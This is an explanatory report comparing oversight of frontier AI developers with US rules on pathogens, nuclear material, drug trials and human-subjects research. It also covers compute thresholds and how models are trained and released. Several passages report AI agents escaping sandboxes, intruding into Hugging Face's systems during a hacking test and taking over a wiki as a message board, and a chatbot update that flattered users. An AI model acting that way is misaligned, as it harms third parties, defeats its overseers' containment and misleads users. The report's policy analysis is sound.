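# Are AI firms ignoring the rules for high-risk research? The laws, promises and reviews that apply to frontier AI models

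## What the claim says and how frontier models are built

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, builds these models. The same model can answer questions, write software and, once its developer connects it to tools, work through long tasks on a computer as an "agent". Governments have for decades controlled research whose accidents can hurt people far from the laboratory, such as work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. Critics of the AI industry say its research is now dangerous in a similar way but is not similarly controlled. Some also accuse the companies of ignoring existing rules.

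The argument intensified in 2026, after AI agents got out of the sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, their operators ran them in. The technology writer Glyn Moody counted three major cases by early September. Two involved OpenAI's agents, and one of these was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The third happened outside industry, at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government-funded body that tests models. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects to the popular use of "rogue" for these events because it treats software as a person and hides the issues that matter.

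### The comparison with dangerous laboratories

On 20 October 2026, the virologist Angela Rasmussen satirised the incidents in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026). She retells them as a series of laboratory leaks, with numbered laboratories in place of companies. Lab 1 loses a virus that infects a competitor, and admits this only because the competitor is about to report it. Lab 2 also has a leak, and has boasted of engineering viruses so dangerous that only a few powerful laboratories may know about them. Lab 1's viruses then infect the government of Australia, and Labs 3 and 4 disclose their own breaches. After each episode, an imagined bystander asks questions such as whether somebody should investigate before the work continues, whether the government should regulate these people more strictly, and whether Congress is still there.

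Rasmussen's joke rests on a real contrast with virology, which she writes is "regulated at the institutional, local, federal, and sometimes international level". She adds that virologists may not take catastrophic risks. She is also defending her own field, since her subtitle mocks people who say that virologists cannot regulate themselves. Her piece is good evidence of how AI development looks to a scientist who works under such rules, but it is weak evidence about AI law. She complains that nobody outside the laboratories steps in, which can be true even if no one has broken a law.

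*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that circulated that November and lists no author or organisation, makes the same comparison seriously. It proposes to treat AI "the way America already treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, and weapons systems". Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with required safeguards for each, but AI developers write their own scales. The Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories, while outside researchers usually reach an AI company after something has gone wrong. A new weapon must pass safety reviews and independent tests before soldiers use it. The paper finds no equivalent for AI, although the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial models into military and intelligence work.

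Its remedies follow the same models. Federal agencies would publish AI hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models. Defence suppliers that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties. The paper describes the present as "no referee, no rulebook, no accountability". That is slightly overstated, since California already has a frontier AI statute. It is also hard to reconcile with the accusation that companies ignore the rules, which assumes that rules exist.

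### Three charges that need different evidence

Critics often combine several accusations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, did so in a letter of 16 September to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026), which Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute also signed. The signatories wrote of AI models "committing cybersecurity crimes", complained that outsiders cannot tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments", and asked Congress for mandatory standards, arguing that today's arrangements reach only as far as the companies allow. The letter thus combines three charges that have to be proved separately: breaking a binding rule, breaking a promise, and working lawfully where no rule exists.

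A binding rule is a statute, regulation, licence condition or court order that a public authority can enforce. Suppose a state requires developers to report any critical safety incident, a category defined in law, within a fixed number of days, and a developer misses the deadline. To prove the breach, an investigator would need to show that the rule was in force on that date, that it covered both the company and this kind of event, and, from internal records, when staff learned of the incident. Some offences also require proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to establish when a software agent did the act and no employee told it to. A model cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, so a prosecutor would have to attribute the act to a person or a company. A judgment, a regulator's finding or an admission would settle the matter. ARI's letter contains none of these and names no statute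 that a company has broken.

A company breaks a promise if, for example, it announces that it will run a certain test before every release and then releases a model without running it. Showing this requires a record of what the company did and the wording of the promise on the day of release, because companies revise these texts. The exact wording matters, since "we will test" commits a company to more than "we aim to test". Outsiders cannot check whether a developer has kept to terms that they cannot read. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

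A company can also act lawfully because no rule covers what it does. For example, it might train a powerful model and let its own engineers use it for months without notifying anyone, in a place where no law requires notice. To establish that this is lawful, an investigator has to go through each law that might apply and show that none covers the conduct. Whether a rule should exist is a separate question, which facts about the company cannot settle by themselves. Much of the blame, if there is any, falls on legislators. Raj Panjabi (2026) argues along these lines in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, saying that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calling for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

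One event can fit any of the three. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody writes that the company seems to have known for many months before it told the public. OpenAI broke the law by waiting if a reporting duty covered the event at that time, and it broke its word if it had promised to disclose such events. If neither applied, the delay was lawful, even if it looks bad.

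### Statutes, orders, promises and policies

Much of the confusion between the charges comes from documents that look alike but differ greatly in legal force. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a single week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and a draft of a bipartisan Great American AI Act was circulating. Only the executive order had any legal force, and it mainly bound government agencies.

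A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Unlike a draft bill, it binds everyone it covers until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, is an example. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices in carrying out the act will affect AI governance well beyond California.

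An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies under their command. It can change what those agencies buy, study or demand, within powers that a constitution or statute already grants. It cannot by itself create a new crime or a general duty for private companies, and the next president can withdraw it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires. Regulators can't enforce the promise itself, but it can still cause legal trouble because consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead customers about what they do. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. It also tells them to check each one against their statements to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and against their duties under state and local law.

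A company policy is a firm's decision about its own conduct, and the firm can usually change it. The most relevant kind here is the safety framework, a published document in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks and identifies shared elements: thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, security for the model's files, and restrictions on how people may use the model. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, opens with identifying such capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents, including reports to outsiders, and another on how the company may change the framework.

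Company policy and law increasingly overlap. A statute can require a company to publish a framework and penalise departures from it, which makes the company's own commitments binding. When METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies to adapt, it drew first on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and second on SB 53. METR said it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels, which is a warning against assuming that a compliant framework is safe.

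### The case against the comparison

One reply to the critics is that many laws already apply to AI companies. Statutes on computer intrusion, fraud and copyright contain no general exemption for AI developers, and people injured by a product can sue. On this view, an AI company is like any other company, and critics are wrong to call it lawless just because it has no special statute.

Another reply is that rules built around locked rooms and inventories do not transfer neatly to AI models. An inspector can find, count and license a vial of virus or a kilogram of enriched uranium, and scientists mostly know its hazard before work begins. A developer learns much of what a model can do only by training and testing it, and the knowledge that might help a poisoner also helps a chemistry student. Anyone can also copy a model's files in minutes.

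Both points have merit, but neither refutes the critics. General law mostly applies after harm has occurred, whereas the critics want something closer to prior approval, where someone other than the researcher must agree before the work starts or the product is released. The ease of copying is a reason for more care before release, since nobody can recall a file once strangers have it.

People can oppose particular AI laws without believing that existing law is enough. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it replaces state laws, because he considers a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Some developers want more. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, describes AI as a race "run without rules" and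 asks for mandatory government tests before the most advanced models are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urges governments to enact safety and security requirements. A large company may have commercial reasons to prefer one uniform rule that it can afford to follow. Even so, these statements make it hard to dismiss the complaint about missing rules as coming from outsiders who do not understand the work.

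### From raw data to a released model

Whether a rule applies often depends on what stage a model has reached. Developers start by collecting data. They copy enormous quantities of web pages, books and computer code, buy or license more, and remove duplicates and junk. Some also filter out material that could help someone make a weapon. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this filtering as the earliest of five safeguards.

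Pre-training comes next and uses most of the text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The training program then measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months.

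The pre-trained model has wide knowledge but is an unreliable assistant. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, reward answers that people or other models rate highly, and give it problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming problems. Post-training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also make the model much more capable, so a review of only the pre-trained version could miss a good deal of what the final model can do.

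Developers test intermediate versions of a model during training. Company staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They may first weaken its safeguards to see its full ability. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of their hacking skills when they got into Hugging Face's systems. GovAI treats such evaluations as the basis for deciding whether to release a model and on what terms.

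Engineers can start using a new model on the company's own code and on research into the next model well before release, when the public may not know that it exists. ARI asks for closer examination of models before internal use as well as before public release. The request matters because a law that takes effect only on release doesn't cover training, testing or internal use, and the Hugging Face intrusion began during a test.

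Release means making the model available to people outside the company. If the developer offers it through an app or a programming interface, the model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account. If the developer makes the weights downloadable, users run their own copies and can strip out the safeguards. After release, a developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each question, and any of these can change what it can do. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

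### Why laws count arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would double the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

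The estimate is rough. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only that fraction counts. The formula also describes pre-training best. Later training, abandoned runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data need separate treatment, and a law has to specify which of them to include.

The doubling in the example would take the model past a threshold that lawmakers have used. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill's drafters set the threshold high to cover frontier models and exclude routine commercial AI. Developers above it would have to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Such a threshold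 is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and because few organisations can afford to reach it.

But the compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. To account for this, the bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Until then, a developer that built a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the bill.

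## How pathogen, nuclear, drug and human-subjects research is controlled

American law controls dangerous research in two ways. Some rules apply to anyone who holds certain materials or does certain things, such as giving a patient an untested drug. Others are conditions of federal funding, and a laboratory without it can mostly ignore them. A university virologist with a federal grant works under both kinds of rules, while a privately funded biology company may work under neither. The comparison with AI therefore depends heavily on which research a critic has in mind.

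### Rules that bind everyone

The strictest biological rules cover select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as severe threats to people, animals or crops. The anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin are examples. The eCFR section *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to have a certificate of registration, with some exemptions.

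An applicant first names a Responsible Official, who answers for compliance. The Attorney General runs a security check on that official, on the organisation and on anyone who owns or controls it. At public universities and government agencies, only the official is checked. Regulators can inspect the site and ask for its security, biosafety and emergency plans before they issue a certificate. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, named agents and named activities. A laboratory needs approval before it does something new with an agent it already holds. Other sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also require clearance for staff who will handle the agents, and separate approval for a short list of experiments, such as making an agent resistant to the drug doctors would use against it.

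The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run this system as the Federal Select Agent Program, which carried out 196 inspections in 2024. A laboratory must report a release immediately if it exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a reference site. Inspectors who find a serious problem can suspend work with one agent, one scientist's projects or the use of one room, according to the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. A laboratory with repeated failings has 30 days to fix them or must follow a corrective plan. Federal law also allows civil fines, and up to five years in prison for unregistered possession.

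In its 2024 annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program judged registered laboratories compliant overall and found that no incident had put the public at significant risk. But the program was judging its own system over a single year, and some earlier years were much worse. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a bacterium on the select agent list, and the university did not report it. The CDC found out in 2007 and halted the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. In 2015 the Defense Department admitted that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for about a decade while its staff believed they had killed it.

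The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also requires a company to get a licence before it holds enriched uranium or plutonium, or builds a reactor, even a small one for research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues most of these licences. Reactor applicants submit a safety analysis that describes possible accidents and how the design would contain them. NRC engineers question the analysis, a committee of outside experts reviews major applications, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at operating power reactors, and operators must report the most serious events within an hour. A company that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its licence, and wilful possession without a licence can bring ten years in prison.

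The Department of Energy supervises most of its own nuclear laboratories, so private nuclear firms face more outside scrutiny than the government does. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

Nuclear licensing has failed both in vetting applicants and in overseeing reactor safety. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, used a fake company to obtain an NRC licence for radioactive sources in 28 days. They then altered the licence and arranged to buy far more material than the original allowed. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner run it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had corroded a hole through the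 reactor vessel's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

Drug law applies later in the research. A company can design a compound and test it on cells and animals without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the first human trial, it must file an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and the trial plan. The FDA then has 30 days to look for unreasonable risks. It can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial until the company deals with the problem. If the FDA does not object, the trial may start after the 30 days without a permit. An ethics board must also expressly approve the plan. Both requirements apply no matter who pays for the trial, although some studies of drugs already on the market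 are exempt from the FDA filing.

During the trial, the company must tell the FDA within seven days about any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days about other serious and unexpected reactions. The FDA can inspect trial sites, bar investigators from further trials and refer cases for prosecution. But in 2007 the health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of sites over the previous several years.

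The best-known failure is the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The FDA and an ethics board had both reviewed the trial. The FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers and had treated Gelsinger although his blood tests should have excluded him. Prior approval depends on what researchers tell the reviewers before and during the work.

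### Rules that come with federal money

The Common Rule, a regulation shared by about twenty federal departments and agencies, governs the human-subjects research they conduct or fund. It grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. An institution that wants federal money for such research signs an assurance that it will comply. An institutional review board must approve each study before it begins, unless the study is exempt. The board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It checks that participants can give informed consent and that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. The institution must promptly report unexpected harms and serious breaches. The main penalty for breaking the rule is the loss of federal support.

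A private company that uses its own money to study people does not have to follow the Common Rule unless it has agreed to or a state law requires it. If the company is testing a drug, the FDA's similar rules apply instead. Even where the Common Rule applies, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. These boards exist to protect participants, so they are a poor model for a committee meant to judge dangers to the wider public.

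Boards also vary in quality. In 2009 GAO investigators sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel on people. Two rejected it, and one approved it unanimously. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died at Johns Hopkins University after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that the university's board had approved. In response, federal officials suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The suspension shows that losing funding can be a severe sanction, at least for an institution that depends on it.

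The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, controls genetic engineering in the same way. Its NIH Guidelines cover work with synthetic genetic material and recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. NIH (2026) calls the guidelines a "term and condition of award", and each institution must register a biosafety committee with the agency. The committee assesses the hazard and the containment. Riskier experiments need its approval before they begin, less risky ones can begin once the scientist has notified it, and many routine ones are exempt. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a medically important drug, also need approval from NIH.

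NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. They must also publish the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025. Compliance with reporting rules has been poor in the past. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked researchers running similar gene therapy trials for their records and learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which the researchers had reported only 39 as the guidelines required.

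NIH proposed a replacement in August 2026. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. It would apply to all such laboratory work at any institution with NIH funding, even if someone else paid for the project. NIH also asked for ideas on "encouraging voluntary compliance" at institutions it does not fund, because the policy would not bind them. The draft was still under consideration in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes.

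### The unsettled policy on dangerous pathogens

Biosafety committees mainly assess whether a laboratory can contain an organism. Since 2012, separate federal policies have addressed whether scientists should create it in the first place. The first came after teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. By 2017 the government had issued three overlapping policies, and in May 2024 it announced a single policy to replace them. According to a guide from COGR, an association of research universities, the new policy covered research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Work that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would have needed review by both a federal department and the scientist's own institution.

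The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days and halt certain projects in the meantime. NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended its support for such research elsewhere, as the University of Maine told its researchers. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

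The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that is likely enough to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include easier spread, resistance to treatment, infection of new species and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets this definition. If it might, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a new federal body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days. The federal body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Each year the federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project does not meet the definition.

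Under the policy, if work already under way turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution or scientist that fails to report can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for further life-science funding for up to five years.

In late 2026 this system had mostly not been put into practice. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers that paused projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. About 40 projects were paused, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese magazine article on the dispute. The article also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such research, thinks the policy is so uncertain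 in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the policy's breadth. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

The policy's requirements depend on federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science funds must also look for dangerous research funded by others and report it each year. An institution that takes no such funds is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although refusing could count against it if it later applies for them. The US Government concedes in a footnote that stopping such research at all American entities would require a new statute.

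Tying oversight to funding can also lead to disputes over who paid for what. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. NIH said the researchers should have consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH grants had supported only the tools and techniques.

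### What a private laboratory can do

The table compares the six regimes. The entries for private firms refer to firms in the field each regime regulates and don't cover whether any of these rules apply to AI companies.

| Regime | Trigger | Prior approval | Reach over private firms | Incident reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Holding, using or transferring a listed agent | Federal registration and security checks | Full | Immediately for releases | Suspension, fines, prison |
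| Nuclear licensing | Holding nuclear material or building a reactor | Licence | Full | Within an hour for the gravest reactor events | Fines, loss of licence, prison |
| FDA rules on drug trials | Giving an investigational drug to people | Ethics board approves; FDA has 30 days to object | Full | 7 or 15 days for serious, unexpected reactions | Clinical hold, disqualification, prosecution |
| Common Rule | Federally funded research on people | Ethics board | Mainly firms with federal money | Promptly | Loss of funding |
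| NIH Guidelines | Genetic engineering at an NIH-funded institution | Biosafety committee for riskier work; NIH for a few experiments | Mainly firms with NIH money | 30 days; immediately for some exposures | Loss of funding |
| Pathogen policy of July 2026 | Federally funded work that could make an agent more dangerous | Institutional committee, federal review body and funding agency | Mainly firms with federal money | 24 hours if work crosses the line | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |

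A company with no federal funding can try to make an unlisted virus spread more easily between mammals without a federal official's approval, unless the altered virus falls within a listed category and so requires select agent registration. The NIH Guidelines and the July 2026 policy do not bind the company, and human-subjects rules do not apply because the experiment involves no volunteers. Laws on workplace safety, waste and biological weapons still apply, and some cities have their own rules.

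The authorities may know very little about such a place. In December 2022, for example, a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits. It held about a thousand mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens such as HIV and the malaria parasite. The CDC found no select agents among the labels, so it had little authority over the site. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* uses the term "gray zone" for laboratories, hobbyists and new companies that handle dangerous materials at the edge of normal protocols or outside them, and predicts that AI will increase their number.

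The critics' simplest claim, that AI companies escape rules that bind everyone else doing dangerous research, is therefore wrong about much of biology. A private company that alters an unlisted virus has about as little need for prior federal approval as the critics say AI companies have. The claim is much stronger when AI is compared with select agents, nuclear material or drug trials, which Congress considered dangerous enough to regulate regardless of who funds the work.

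### Whether the analogy holds

Haydn Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the advanced chips used for training are AI's scarce input, in reply to sceptics of the nuclear analogy who object that AI has no controlled material for an inspector to count. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. On this measure, the materials for AI are easier to monitor than those for a bomb. His argument covers large training runs, and he grants that major improvements in algorithms, or in methods of spreading training over many sites, would weaken it. Tracking chips also doesn't control a finished model once someone has stolen it, because a model, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

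The objection that AI has no agreed hazard levels is harder to answer. Biology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, each with specified equipment and practices, and a scientist can look up the usual level for a known microbe. No such list can cover a model whose abilities become clear only in training, but regulators in other fields deal with uncertain hazards too. The FDA does not know whether a new drug is safe when the first trial begins, so it asks for evidence from animals, lets a few people take the drug and requires further evidence before larger trials. The July 2026 pathogen policy replaced fixed lists with judgements about likely outcomes, and it relies on the duty to stop and report when an experiment produces a surprise. The complaints about its vague wording suggest that such flexibility makes rules less clear.

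Belfield proposes a similar sequence for AI. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments. Eventually the runs might need approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. He compares the assessments to the safety cases that operators prepare for nuclear plants. But nuclear engineers can predict a reactor core's behavior much more accurately than developers can predict a model's abilities, so an approval before training would rest on weaker evidence.

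Like AI, biology and nuclear physics have faced the problem of easy copying, in their case of published information, and neither has solved it. American law treats certain nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this law to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 2012, after months of argument over whether to withhold details, journals published both bird flu studies in full. These episodes weaken the claim that other fields have working controls on dangerous knowledge. They are also a reason to review work before it starts, since later controls did little.

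Supporters of the analogy can point to the early history of genetic engineering, when scientists accepted limits before anyone had been harmed. In July 1974 eleven researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, including some that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Nobody knew whether such bacteria would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, joined by lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait, but that most of the work could resume with containment matched to the estimated risk, such as the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH turned these principles into its first guidelines for this research in 1976.

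This history shows that regulators don't have to wait for an accident or for settled science. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as experience showed that most of the feared hazards were small. A sceptic could take that as proof that the alarm was exaggerated, but the pause was short and the field grew quickly afterwards. The difference in funding matters more for the comparison with AI. Most of the scientists at Asilomar depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce the agreement through funding, whereas frontier AI developers are competing companies that rely mainly on private capital.

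The same gap worried legislators in the 1970s. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the NIH rules to private industry, but all of them failed. Companies generally said they would comply voluntarily. Some local governments went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976, and the next year it passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, public or private. The biotechnology company Biogen opened there a few years later, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres. The binding rule did not keep companies away, although the city's universities would have attracted them in any case.

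## Where those research rules reach AI developers

Few research rules apply to AI developers as directly as Cambridge's ordinance applies to the city's laboratories. Training a frontier model involves no listed pathogens, uranium or patients, and most of the funding is private. Research rules therefore apply to AI companies only when they do something else, such as run a laboratory study, handle nuclear weapons information or ship chips abroad.

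### Experiments on users

Technology companies constantly experiment on their customers. Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, according to *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers*, and a typical user of Microsoft's Bing search engine was in about fifteen on a given day. AI developers do the same with chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, then released it widely. The company withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas.

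Federal law did not require an ethics board to approve that test, because the Common Rule generally does not cover research that a company funds itself. Officials considered extending the rule to some privately funded clinical trials but dropped the idea, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The rule also covers only studies designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A study meant only to show a company which version of its product customers prefer may fall outside the rule, even if a federal agency pays for it.

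The best-known test of these limits came from Facebook. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some cheerful or gloomy posts from about 689,000 users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive ones. The effect was tiny, but when the study appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. Facebook pointed to its general terms of use. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, said its ethics board had not needed to review the study because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers saw only the results.

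The journal's policy required authors to follow the Common Rule. Its editors published a statement of concern about consent, but they accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to comply, and they did not retract the paper. Journal policies are a weak substitute for law, and they have no effect on a company that never publishes. Universities are a better substitute, since many apply the Common Rule to all their research on people regardless of funding, according to the federal health department, HHS. But a company can avoid university rules by running the experiment itself, as the Cornell case shows.

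Some states go further. Maryland has applied the federal requirements to all human-subjects research in the state since 2002. Two law professors argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken this law and asked the attorney general to act, but the state did not bring a case. New York requires committee review of some privately funded research, but its definition refers to interventions on a person's body, and California's statute covers medical experiments. Neither law fits a test of chatbot wording very well. The rules are much clearer when a company tests an AI diagnostic tool on patients. If the tool counts as a medical device, the FDA's regulations generally require an ethics board to approve the study, whoever funds it.

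### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some experiments on people are meant to find out how dangerous a model is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be useful to someone trying to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, each had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Staff gave them goals but no instructions.

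The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Only four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

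This is weak evidence that AI is safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

The trial probably had more ethical review than federal law required. Advarra, a commercial review board, approved the plan and all amendments, and every participant gave written consent. The two funders named in the paper are private. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that AI companies founded, and Sentinel Bio is a non-profit. The Common Rule did not apply unless the trial also received federal money. The city's ordinance probably did cover the genetic engineering.

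Ethics boards do not judge dangers to the wider public. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Each of the two funders had a representative on the board, but neither had authority over the trial's design. Nobody in this process had any say over whether the companies could release the models.

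Other tests of this kind need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied ten people without a science background and 47 with one as they answered biology questions or wrote code. Biosafety rules do not apply to such a study because nobody handles an organism.

### Models that design organisms

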